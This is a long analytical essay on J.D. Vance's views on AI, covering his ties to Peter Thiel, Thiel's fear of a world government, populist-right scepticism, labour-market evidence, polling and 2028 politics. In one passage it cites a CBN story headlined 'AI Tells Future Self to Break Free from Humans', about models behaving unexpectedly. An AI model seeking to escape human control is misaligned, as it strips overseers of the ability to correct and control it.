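Vance had other technology allies by 2024. Three people told Dwoskin and Zakrzewski that Sacks, Thiel and Jacob Helberg, then an adviser to Palantir, had repeatedly called Trump to urge him to choose Vance as his running mate. Sacks played down his role, saying he was "probably one of a thousand people" who had offered Trump an opinion. That June, Sacks hosted a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home, where Trump and Vance met more than 50 technology executives and other donors. Elon Musk and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz also backed Trump. The Free Press noted that Thiel gave nothing to Trump's campaign that year.

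Vance was by then raising money for other politicians. Axios reported that organisers credited him with bringing in more than $1 million for a super PAC supporting Bernie Moreno, who won the Republican nomination for Ohio's other Senate seat in March 2024.

These allies disagree about AI, so Vance could not simply have adopted their opinion. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and his firm became a founding donor to Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state AI laws. Musk supported California's SB 1047 and, in September 2026, the call for a slowdown.

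Several people from Thiel's circle also took government jobs. Mathews (2024), in *How Peter Thiel’s network of right-wing techies is infiltrating Donald Trump’s White House*, reported before the inauguration that many were heading for official or advisory posts. Sacks had been a senior executive at PayPal. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had been Thiel's chief of staff. Ken Howery, who co-founded PayPal with Thiel, was Trump's nominee for ambassador to Denmark, according to the *J.D. Vance* page on LittleSis, a website that tracks powerful people's connections.

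Sacks and Kratsios, not Vance, had formal responsibility for AI policy, so any influence Thiel's ideas had on it may have come mainly through them.

Thiel and his associates also have money at stake. Palantir and Anduril, a weapons company backed by Thiel's network, both sell AI to the military. Vance had a small investment in Anduril when Dwoskin and Zakrzewski wrote. Such companies could profit from light regulation and high defence spending, whether or not anyone influenced Vance's views.

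Vance's relationship with Thiel may matter again in 2028. The two convened a 2019 meeting in Rockbridge, Ohio, that led to a conservative donor network, according to a summary of a Washington Post report by the news aggregator Particle. The network has hired pollsters and data analysts for the 2026 midterms and the next presidential race.

### What Thiel fears

Thiel once took the danger of AI seriously enough to give more than $1 million to the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded and which studied how to make superintelligence safe. He now sees people like Yudkowsky as a danger.

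He explained why to Ross Douthat in June 2025, a month after Douthat's interview with Vance. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nuclear weapons, engineered germs or AI could destroy humanity.
2. People who fear this will want an authority that can stop anyone, anywhere, from building such things.
3. Only a world government could do that.
4. Nobody could escape a world government or compete with it, so it could easily become a permanent tyranny.

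Thiel puts this in Christian terms. He thinks the Antichrist, the false saviour whom many Christians expect to rule before the end of the world, would take power by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising safety.

Thiel thinks that technological progress outside computing has been slow since about 1970, which makes him more wary of stopping AI. He told Ross Douthat that he did not expect AI to transform everything, but he saw little else that might end the stagnation. In 2018 he said that "when the pie is not growing, everything becomes zero-sum", according to Stanford University's *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics* (2018). On this view, a long pause in AI would make politics more bitter.

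In September 2025 Thiel gave a series of private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco. The Washington Post obtained recordings and reported that he named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of the kind of person he meant by the term. Gil Duran, a journalist and fierce critic of Thiel, had studied his earlier speeches on the subject and called them a fusion of "Nazi political theory and scripture" in The Nerd Reich's *Inside Peter Thiel’s Secret Antichrist Lectures* (2025). Thiel often draws on Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who joined the Nazi party.

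One can take Thiel's worry seriously without accepting his theology. An authority able to stop AI everywhere would need to inspect every large data centre and punish countries that refused. But the third step of his argument is doubtful, because governments already restrict dangerous technology without a world government. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspects nuclear sites in many countries without governing them. Thiel could reply that its inspectors did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. If a single escaped superintelligence could kill everyone, frightened people might demand something much stronger than inspections.

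### Where the two men agree and differ

Thiel and Vance both distrust calls to regulate AI, but for different reasons. In June 2026 Vance said that the heads of AI companies had an incentive to be "super dystopian" because it was "a form of viral marketing", and that people who are scared of a product assume it works. Thiel instead thinks that frightening talk about AI could lead to tyranny. Vance also accepts more regulation than Thiel's argument seems to allow, since Vance has said that careful rules can make people safer.

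Vance and Thiel sound most alike on world government. In September 2026, Vance mocked the AI companies for proposing "a one-world governance structure". Thiel had used the phrase "one-world governance" with Douthat the year before. But Vance's fear could also have come from his upbringing among evangelicals. Many American evangelicals have long expected the Antichrist to rule through a world government, and Vance writes in his essay for The Lamp that as a boy he was "pretty confident that the Antichrist walked among us".

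Vance is also willing to use international bodies. He said in June 2026 that under the Iran deal, Americans, Iranians and the International Atomic Energy Agency would work together to destroy Iran's enriched uranium. He evidently does not think that inspecting one dangerous technology leads to world government.

Vance and Thiel both see China as a warning of what AI can do in the hands of a dictatorship, but they disagree about Pope Leo. At the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June 2026, Thiel accused Leo of inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for AI regulation, according to *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026). He objected to stronger international oversight (Nolan, 2026, *Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo of Serving as Chinese Communist Agent*). Vance had recently called what he had read of Leo's letter on AI "very profound". Thiel's charge makes some sense if the West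 would obey new rules and China would not, but the pope was asking every country to accept limits.

Vance agrees with Thiel that the country needs more innovation, but he blames different things for the lack of it. NOTUS's *JD Vance Tries to Bridge the Divide Between Tech and Populism* reports that, at a 2025 summit organised by Andreessen Horowitz, he said the "hunger for cheap labor" had been bad for innovation. A factory owner who can hire cheap workers abroad has less reason to buy better machines at home. Thiel puts more blame on regulation and on a culture that has become afraid of risk. Vance's explanation fits his support for restricting immigration and trade.

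Thiel clearly changed Vance's mind about religion. Vance had assumed that clever people were atheists, but he thought Thiel was "possibly the smartest person I'd ever met", and Thiel was a Christian. Vance also discovered René Girard through him. Girard was a French thinker who argued that people compete for things because others want them, and that communities unite by blaming a scapegoat. Vance also credits Thiel in his 2026 book *Communion*, according to *The Great U-Turn*, a review in the Protestant journal American Reformer.

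Yet Thiel's and Vance's faith makes them uneasy about different things. Thiel looks for the Antichrist among those who want to stop AI. In the podcast interview where the host asked him about the end times, Lotz reported, Vance saw "spiritual dark energy" around some of the ways people treat and use AI.

Thiel and Vance also differ on economics. Thiel told the economist Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that he was "still mostly a libertarian". Vance said in June 2026 that the Industrial Revolution had made the rich much richer, which led to fascism and communism in Europe, and that AI might similarly increase inequality. He wanted workers to bargain together, since no single worker could negotiate with Dario Amodei, and he called labour unions "a very important model". He doubted that governments could tax the money back after letting AI companies gather trillions of dollars.

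### "A communist technology"

Vance made those remarks on *The Diary of a CEO*, a podcast by the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett, in an episode recorded on 15 June 2026. When Bartlett asked whether he was scared that AI would cause unemployment, Vance said inequality and surveillance scared him more. "A friend of mine once said that AI is fundamentally a communist technology," he said, according to the transcript from The Singju Post (2026). He reasoned that both states and companies can use it to watch people in "very profound and different ways".

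Vance did not name the friend, but it was very probably Thiel. Thiel had said "Crypto is libertarian and AI is communist" at Stanford in January 2018, and Vance calls him "a good friend" in his essay. Vance had already taken up the idea at a Bitcoin conference in Las Vegas on 28 May 2025, according to *JD Vance at Bitcoin Event Weighs In On Whether AI Is Communist Technology* (Crouse, 2025).

In a talk that Mind Matters (2021) published, Thiel said AI is communist "because it's centralized". Neither he nor Vance uses the word to mean that AI will let workers own the factories. Thiel added that the computer "knows more about you, than you know about yourself", and that "Communist China loves AI, and dislikes crypto". In a 2019 lecture that Boing Boing (2019) quotes, he listed AI with "big data, centralized databases, surveillance" and compared it to the all-seeing eye of Sauron in *The Lord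 of the Rings*.

The idea recalls the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners fail because they can't gather what millions of people know about their own needs and work. A government with enough data and a powerful enough AI might gather much more of that knowledge. That could make central planning easier, and it would certainly make surveillance of everyone easier.

Vance kept the argument about surveillance and left out the one about economics. He said he did not want a social credit system "powered by AI", meaning one that scores citizens and restricts what low scorers may do. In his example, someone can't buy a beer because "some tech CEO" has given him a low score, using an algorithm that nobody understands. The example describes a private company abusing its power rather than communism. Vance fears that somebody unaccountable, in government or business, will know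 enough about people to control them.

AI can be decentralised. Someone can download a small model and run it on a laptop without sending data to anyone, which is one reason Vance has favoured open-source models. Centralisation comes from large data centres and from collecting people's records in one place, and laws could limit that collection.

The remark is awkward for both men because Thiel co-founded Palantir, whose software lets an agency combine records from separate databases and search them together. In 2025 the Army signed an agreement that lets it buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's software and services over ten years, and the immigration service agreed to pay about $30 million for a system that helps it find people to deport. Palantir says that its customers control their own data and that its software logs who views what data. Those logs are a useful safeguard if someone independent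 checks them. Vance did not mention Palantir in the interview, although its work is much closer to what he described than anything a chatbot does.

### Do the ties explain Vance's positions?

Vance has written about his friendship with Thiel, and election filings and news reports document Thiel's financial backing. The two men's views partly overlap, but it is much harder to show that Thiel caused Vance's positions on AI than to document their ties.

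There is no public message in which Thiel pressed Vance on AI policy, no public account from someone who was present when he did, and no publicly known change in Vance's position soon after they talked. Any of these would be good evidence that Thiel influenced Vance's position on AI. Dwoskin and Zakrzewski do say that years of conversations with Thiel and others turned Vance from a critic of Trump into a supporter, but that change was not about AI. Vance also disputes their explanation, at least by implication, since he told Bartlett that he had changed his mind "based purely on what I saw from the outside".

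The "communist technology" line is the best evidence that Vance has adopted one of Thiel's ideas about AI. But the idea makes AI sound more dangerous, and a politician who believed it would have a reason to regulate the technology.

*Where J.D. Vance Gets His Weird, Terrifying Techno-Authoritarian Ideas* (Duran, 2024), published in The New Republic, is an early version of the critics' case. It calls Thiel Vance's benefactor but argues that both men were inspired by Curtis Yarvin, a little-known software developer who wants to replace democracy with rule by something like a chief executive. Thiel invested in Yarvin's company, and Vance cited Yarvin in 2021 when he said that Trump should fire large numbers of civil servants. If Duran is right, Thiel and Vance may think alike because they read the same writer, which weakens the case that one persuaded the other. Yarvin's ideas about who should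 rule also have little bearing on whether anyone should test frontier AI models.

Another critic, the investor Del Johnson, told his followers in 2024 that venture capitalists would use Vance for "regulatory capture". Vance makes the same accusation against AI companies. Johnson's charge could be true even if Thiel never changed Vance's mind, as long as Vance's policies benefit the people who paid for his rise.

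Thiel's support evidently doesn't determine what a person thinks about AI. Dwoskin and Zakrzewski count Sam Altman among his protégés, and Altman has warned of losing control of AI and asked for regulation. Thiel also gave money to Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who wants much stricter AI rules than Vance does.

Vance's support for antitrust action is weak proof of his independence from technology investors, though it is often cited as proof and Thiel wrote in 2014 that "competition is for losers". Breaking up Google would help the startups that Thiel's circle invests in. Vance's praise for Lina Khan is better evidence, because her agency also challenged takeovers of smaller companies, and selling a startup to a larger firm is one of the main ways its investors make money. His enthusiasm for unions is even harder to explain as a favour to investors. He has also continued to object to AI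 that concentrates power in large technology companies, most recently in a July 2026 interview that The Daily Wire reported.

Trump's positions explain much of what Vance says about regulation more simply than Vance's ties to Thiel do. When reporters asked Vance in May 2026 about mandatory reviews of new models, he told them what Trump wanted. A vice president with no ties to Thiel would probably have said much the same.

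Thiel may also not have needed to persuade Vance. He had known Vance for years before he spent $15 million on him, and a person familiar with Thiel's thinking told Dwoskin and Zakrzewski that Thiel saw Vance as "a generational bet". If Thiel picked someone who already shared enough of his outlook, his money could have affected AI policy without changing Vance's mind. A federal privacy law that restricted Palantir's government work would be a good test of Vance's independence, because his stated fear of surveillance would give him a reason to support it, but Thiel would lose money.

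## Vance and the populist right's distrust of AI

The coalition that put Vance in office includes both technology investors and the populist right, Republicans who prioritize workers, families and national cohesion and distrust large technology companies. Vance says he belongs to both camps, but many leaders of the populist right want much stricter rules for AI than he does.

### Who the sceptics are

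Steve Bannon, who was Trump's chief strategist in 2017 and now hosts the daily programme *War Room*, is the loudest critic of AI on the populist right. In May 2025 he warned that AI would wipe out the entry-level office jobs that people under 30 depend on. He also takes loss of control seriously, and that October he signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public supports it. Glenn Beck, on whose radio show Vance promised "full pedal to the metal", signed it too.

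Senator Josh Hawley has turned his objections into bills, usually with a Democrat as co-sponsor. One would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. Another would make large employers report the jobs they cut because of AI. A third would stop developers from releasing their most advanced systems before taking part in a federal testing programme, which would check for loss of control and other dangers. In a September 2025 speech Hawley said that only humans should drive cars and trucks. He has also objected to data centres raising household electricity bills, as has Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida.

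Religious and family-policy groups worry most about AI's effect on children. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage, campaigned against the ten-year ban on state AI laws because it would have blocked states from regulating chatbots. Some religious leaders also object to AI that could escape human control. In May 2025 two prominent evangelical pastors, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to Trump to support AI that cures diseases but oppose building machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control.

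Wynton Hall, who wrote the 2026 book *Code Red* and is social media director of the right-wing news site Breitbart, is more hopeful about AI. He wants conservatives to have their own programme for it so that the left, China and the big technology companies don't set the terms.

The populist right showed its strength in the fight over preemption, a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. Bannon had guests on his show urge listeners to call their senators, and Hawley promised to force a vote on removing the ban. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, said she had voted for the House bill without knowing it contained the ban and would otherwise have voted no. The Senate removed the ban. When Trump tried again by executive order in December 2025, Bannon blamed the "tech bros" around the president.

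Bannon mainly attacked David Sacks and criticized Vance much less, although Vance held much the same view of state laws as Sacks. Some religious conservatives even see Vance as an ally. In September 2026 the Christian Broadcasting Network ran a story about models behaving in unexpected ways, CBN News' *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans* (2026). The rest of the headline was "JD Vance Warns of 'Frankenstein'". Vance had been mocking AI companies for asking for regulation, but someone who read only the headline would think he shared the fear of machines breaking free.

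### The American Dynamism speech

Vance had tried to reconcile the two camps a month after Paris. On 18 March 2025 he spoke at the American Dynamism Summit in Washington, hosted by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Nextgov's *‘We shouldn’t be afraid of artificial intelligence,’ Vance advises US workers* (2025). A journalist had written that the Paris speech exposed a tension between "techno-optimists" and the populist right. Vance replied "as a proud member of both tribes" that the two need not come into conflict, according to the transcript, *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit* (2025).

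His argument had four steps:

1. New technology makes workers more productive, and their wages then rise.
2. Companies that can get cheap labour, whether abroad or from immigrants, don't bother to innovate.
3. A country that sends its factories abroad eventually loses its lead in design and invention as well.
4. So tariffs and tight borders will push companies to invest in technology at home, and American workers will share in the gains.

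On this account, forty years of globalisation has hurt both workers and technology founders. Vance called cheap labour "a drug that too many American firms got addicted to". He illustrated the third step with shipbuilding. America built three cargo ships every two days in the Second World War and now builds about five commercial ships a year, while China builds more than the rest of the world combined.

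Vance also told a story about a Silicon Valley dinner he attended in 2016 or 2017. At the dinner, he said he feared that people who lost their jobs would lose their sense of purpose, even if someone replaced their income. The head of a multibillion-dollar company answered that "digital, fully immersive gaming" would replace that purpose. Vance's wife texted him under the table that they had to leave.

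The story gives populists a good reason to trust Vance, because it shows he understood an objection many economists miss. A government could pay every redundant worker generously and still leave them without a sense of purpose. But the objection only matters if AI takes people's jobs, and in the same speech Vance said there was "too much fear that AI will simply replace jobs".

### Does AI raise the value of work?

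Vance cited the cash machine as evidence for the first step. He said that people in the 1970s feared it would put bank tellers out of work, but that it made tellers more productive, and that more people now work in customer service in finance than when it arrived. He also told Ross Douthat in May 2025 that there were more bank tellers than before.

Cash machines did help tellers for a while, even though they took over part of the job. The economist James Bessen found that each branch needed about a third fewer tellers once it had the machines. That made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened many more of them, and tellers spent more of their time selling services than counting notes. But the policy writer Matthew Yglesias notes in Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* that the number of tellers peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half. Customers began to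 bank on their phones and had less reason to visit a branch, which removed the need for most of the work tellers did.

Vance gave Douthat a second example, in which trucks drive themselves along the highway and truck drivers sleep more and spend their time on "the last mile of delivery". Yglesias was scathing about this, writing that "lying to people won't help". He saw no technical obstacle to automating the last mile as well, since driverless taxis already worked in several American cities. He wrote that the economic promise of self-driving trucks is that they will eliminate drivers' jobs.

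Vance may be right that trucks will drive themselves on highways first, because highways are simpler than city streets. But his example still implies far fewer drivers. Suppose a delivery takes twelve hours, ten on the highway and two on local roads. If the truck drives itself on the highway, each load needs only two hours of a driver's time, so freight would have to grow sixfold to keep the same number of drivers busy. Cheaper trucking would increase freight somewhat, but even if freight doubled, the work for drivers would fall by two-thirds.

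In any job, employment holds up when a lower price increases sales enough to make up for the labour saved on each unit. This happened with bank branches for about thirty years. Vance assumed it would happen with AI in general, but nobody can know in advance whether it will in every occupation.

Studies of AI's effects on workers have so far found mixed results. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour, and the least experienced improved most. This fits Vance's description of a tool that makes an ordinary worker better. But a company may hire fewer agents if each one can handle more work, and a veteran's experience is worth less if a beginner with the tool performs almost as well.

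In another study, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) used payroll records covering millions of Americans. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations did not suffer this decline. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves. Bannon's warning about workers under 30 fits this finding well.

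Other researchers found very little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and detected no effect of chatbots on their pay or hours. The Budget Lab at Yale University reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was not changing much faster than it had when the internet arrived.

These results are compatible, because a slowdown in hiring beginners in a few occupations barely changes a national average. In early 2026 J. Scott Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, argued that AI was replacing some workers while helping others, because it can do much of what graduates learn from books but is worse at what people learn on the job. Experienced workers can therefore gain from it while beginners struggle to get hired. Infox.ru's *Вэнс* (2026), a Russian news report, cites the Associated Press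 on companies that dismissed staff, gave some of their tasks to AI, and then rehired people because the technology needed more human help than they had expected.

Vance's first step was therefore about half right on the evidence of 2025. AI was raising the value of some people's work, but he offered no help to a 22-year-old who could not get the kind of job where people gain experience. The evidence is also less reassuring than it looks, because it mostly covers chatbots that answered questions, and companies have since started using agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

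Yglesias's best point is that Vance would have "roasted" anyone who told him that moving car-parts factories to Mexico raised productivity, because the gain did nothing for the towns that lost the work. In the American Dynamism speech Vance mocked the people who had told factory workers to "learn to code". Yet he told bank tellers more or less the same thing, that they would be "doing slightly different jobs".

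Vance could answer that a factory that moves to Mexico takes its skills and suppliers with it, while one that automates in Ohio keeps them in America. That difference matters to the country, but it matters little to the worker who has lost his job.

### Cheap labour, tariffs and borders

Some good evidence supports the second step, that cheap labour discourages innovation. From 1942 to 1964 the United States admitted Mexican farm workers, called braceros, on temporary contracts. Congress then ended the programme, partly to raise the wages of American farm workers. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel compared states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had not. Farmers who lost braceros adopted new machines, such as a mechanical tomato harvester, where such machines existed. But farm wages grew no faster in those states than elsewhere.

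The bracero case supports Vance's claim about innovation but undermines his conclusion about workers, because farmers who could not get cheap workers bought machines instead of paying Americans more. Vance's own example has the same problem. He said that a higher wage at McDonald's means more ordering kiosks, and that companies innovating without cheap labour "is a good thing". The kiosks may raise productivity, but they do work that cashiers used to do.

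His international evidence is weaker. He said productivity had stagnated in nearly every country that imported a lot of cheap labour, "from Canada to the UK", and that the connection was "very direct". But British productivity growth collapsed around the financial crisis of 2008, well before the country's largest wave of immigration. The United States had very high immigration in 2022 and 2023, and its productivity grew faster than that of most rich countries.

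AI raises a harder problem for the argument. If a company can hire an AI agent to do a bookkeeper's work for a few dollars a day, AI is itself very cheap labour. Tariffs and border controls can't keep it out, especially when an American company sells it. Vance's plan protects workers from foreign competition, but it might increase competition from AI, since employers who can't hire cheaply abroad have more reason to automate at home.

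Tariffs had not produced the comeback Vance promised. He boasted of 10,000 new manufacturing jobs in the previous month, but American factories employed fewer people at the end of 2025 than when he spoke. That is too short a time to judge a policy that depends on companies building new plants. But tariffs also raise the price of imported machines and parts, which works against the goal of encouraging automation.

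Trump had by then taken the opposite side on automation in at least one case. In December 2024 he backed the dockworkers' union in its fight against automated ports, and said the money automation saved was nowhere near the harm it did to American workers. By Vance's logic, employers of well-paid dockworkers should be buying machines.

### AI wealth and a say for workers

By the summer of 2026 Vance was talking much more about who would own the gains from AI. In June he told Steven Bartlett that he admired unions as a model and that inequality scared him more than unemployment. In an interview a month later, quoted by Hand (2026) in *J.D. Vance, Ownership Advocate*, he connected the idea to Christian economic thought, which he said had offered "a third way" between the free market and socialism for 2,000 years. Hand identifies this as distributism, the doctrine that property should be spread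 widely among families, and notes that it is only about 140 years old. It goes back to Pope Leo XIII's 1891 letter on workers' rights, which Vance praised in the same interview.

Vance took from that letter the idea of giving workers "a sort of say in what's going on". He wanted ordinary people to control what their children see, and to be sure they would not end up unable to buy a home while "some other guy owns 35 mansions". He also repeated his warning that concentrated AI wealth would lead to communism, as he thought concentrated industrial wealth had.

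Britain and the United States had enormous industrial fortunes, but neither became communist. Communists first took power in Russia, which was still mostly a country of peasants. Britain and the United States got unions, income taxes and public pensions, and Vance's warning makes more sense as an argument for reforms of that kind than as a prediction.

The two remedies he likes, unions and ownership, work in different conditions. A union can win its members a share of the gains while the company still needs them, because they can stop work. If AI can do the work without them, a strike does the company little harm, but shares in the company would still pay their owners. Someone who believed Vance's 2025 account, in which AI makes workers more valuable, could reasonably rely on unions, while anyone who expected mass replacement would want workers to own something, or to sign contracts limiting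 automation before they lose their bargaining power.

Little policy had followed by then. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026), published in June, found it unclear how his views might become policy. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford University, told the magazine this was unsurprising because no country seemed to have a worked-out plan for AI's effect on jobs. According to Newsquawk, Vance said in July that workers needed a seat at the table and that the administration had looked at pro-union legislation but not pushed any.

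Vance had a pro-union bill he could support. In March 2025, Hawley and several colleagues introduced the Faster Labor Contracts Act, which would make employers start negotiating soon after their workers vote for a union. One of the sponsors was Bernie Moreno, the Ohio senator for whom Vance had raised money. But nine days after the American Dynamism speech, Trump signed an order that ended collective bargaining at many federal agencies on national security grounds. The order affected government employees, not people who might bargain with an AI company, but it made a pro-union law seem less likely. As a senator, Vance had visited striking car workers in Toledo but opposed the Democrats' main bill to strengthen unions.

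Vance went further at Samford University on 1 December 2026. According to Infox.ru, he warned that AI could create great wealth alongside extreme inequality and make Americans wage slaves in their own country. He called wealth inequality "a real problem" that Republicans "can no longer ignore", according to ABC News' *Vance's midterm postmortem* (2026). This was a major change from his earlier message to investors that people feared too much for their jobs.

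His proposals were much more modest than his diagnosis. Semblen lists a cap on credit card interest rates, a tax credit for people who care for relatives, health subsidies paid directly to individuals, and an expansion of Trump Accounts. These might help families, but the first three are not specific to AI.

Trump Accounts come closest to Vance's idea of ownership. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into an account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and the money is invested in funds that hold American shares. If the shares return 7 percent a year after inflation, the $1,000 will be worth about $3,400 when the child turns 18. That would not protect anyone from becoming a wage slave. An expansion would have to be very large to matter, and Vance did not give a figure.

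The conservative columnist Noah Rothman (2026) thinks Vance is worrying about the wrong thing. In *JD Vance Adopts Democratic Rhetoric on Wealth Inequality*, he cites research finding that the richest Americans' share of wealth has barely changed in three decades if one includes Social Security, the public pension. He also cites WhatsApp, whose founders made billions by giving more than a billion people a free phone service. AI might do the same on a larger scale, with cheap medical advice or tutoring for people who can't afford either now.

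That is a fair reply to anyone who objects to fortunes as such. It is a weaker reply to people who have lost their jobs to AI, because free services don't cover their rent. Rothman's point about Social Security could also weaken his argument. Yglesias notes that taxes on wages pay for the programme, so if AI shrinks wages as a share of the economy, the pension fund will run short sooner, even in a richer country. Social Security, most Americans' largest asset, would then depend on a new tax. Vance has doubted that governments could tax AI companies' money back after letting them accumulate it, and he has not proposed another source of funding.

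### What voters think of AI

AI is unpopular with American voters, though the results depend on what pollsters ask. Around the start of March 2026, NBC News asked about 1,000 registered voters to rate their feelings towards a list of people and things, from very positive to very negative. 26 percent felt positive about AI and 46 percent felt negative. These ratings don't show what voters want the government to do about AI.

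Later that month Quinnipiac University asked about 1,400 adults what AI would do in their day-to-day lives. Fifty-five percent expected it to do more harm than good. Seventy percent thought it would reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56 percent a year earlier. Most respondents therefore disagreed with what Vance had told the American Dynamism Summit about jobs.

Two larger surveys from 2025 show how Republicans compare with Democrats. In June, the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited, more concerned, or equally both. That spring, Gallup asked about 3,100 adults whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules.

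| Answer | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew, June 2025) | 50% | 51% |
| Keep rules for safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly (Gallup, spring 2025) | 79% | 88% |

The parties barely differ, which is rare in American politics. A Republican who attacks AI companies risks little with his own voters, and the 79 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the administration's dislike of rules. But Gallup's question did not mention China, and fewer people would probably support rules if asked to accept a slower pace while China sped up. "Rules" can also mean almost anything from a privacy notice to a licence. Pew found that 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, a gap that may partly reflect who was president.

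People who dislike AI also don't necessarily vote on that basis. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Vance tells Republicans to 'stop licking our wounds' after losses* (2026) that voters in the 2026 midterms named high prices and government corruption among their chief concerns. A candidate might gain more from promising cheaper electricity than from promising safer models, although he could address both by talking about data centres.

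### Is it all for 2028?

Hall has praised Vance for a "techno-populist" path between the two camps. The polls give this some support as an electoral strategy. A candidate who wants American AI to win but also wants strict limits on the companies could appeal both to Republicans who fear China and to those who fear for their jobs. He could also keep the investors' money, as long as those limits are not imposed.

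Critics on the left think this is the purpose of Vance's stance. In *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (Salon), Galbraith (2026) calls the stance a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism. In *Behind Vance's new pivot*, Norman (2026) makes a similar charge about Vance's economic populism and his opposition to the Iran war, and connects both to the circle of former PayPal executives around Peter Thiel.

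Vance certainly has a motive. A Wall Street Journal report, quoted in Political Wire's *JD Vance Embraces Economic Populism* (2026), describes his remarks at Samford as a first step towards a 2028 platform. But the speech fits badly with the idea of moving beyond Trumpism. He defended Trump's tariffs, argued that voters wanted Trump's programme carried out faster, and imitated Trump's dance. *Vance Fires the First Shot in the War for the ’28 Nomination* (Spiering, 2026), a friendly account in The American Conservative, reports that Vance had played golf with Trump the weekend before, and that Trump said afterwards that Vance "did a very good job".

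Several conservatives think that if Vance was making a political calculation, it was a bad one. Rothman expects the talk of inequality to make the nomination harder for him to win. The Patriot Post's *Vance's Alternate Political Vision* (2026) complains that his programme doesn't sound very conservative and adds that recent polls favour Marco Rubio, though one from early December had the two men almost level. Semblen notes that Ben Shapiro, a prominent conservative commentator, said the speech mirrored Democratic priorities. If Vance had cared only about the primary, he might have chosen a safer subject.

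Some of Vance's views also predate any plan to run in 2028. He attacked Google's power and praised Lina Khan in 2024, and by his own account he was arguing with technology executives about work and purpose nearly a decade before the Samford speech. But his view of AI's effect on wages changed from confidence in March 2025 to alarm in December 2026. Over that period, public opinion of AI worsened and the models became far more capable. He could have sincerely changed his mind because of the models or shifted his position because of the polls, and his speeches alone are not enough to tell which.

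Their behaviour would differ once a bill came up that investors disliked. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Hawley's AI bills already have Democratic co-sponsors. The bill that makes employers report job losses caused by AI would be the easiest for Vance to support, since it costs companies little and he could use the reports to check whether his fears about wages are right. The ban on AI companions for minors would be harder for him to support, because companies would lose customers. He has warned about both problems, and he could endorse either bill before declaring that he is running.
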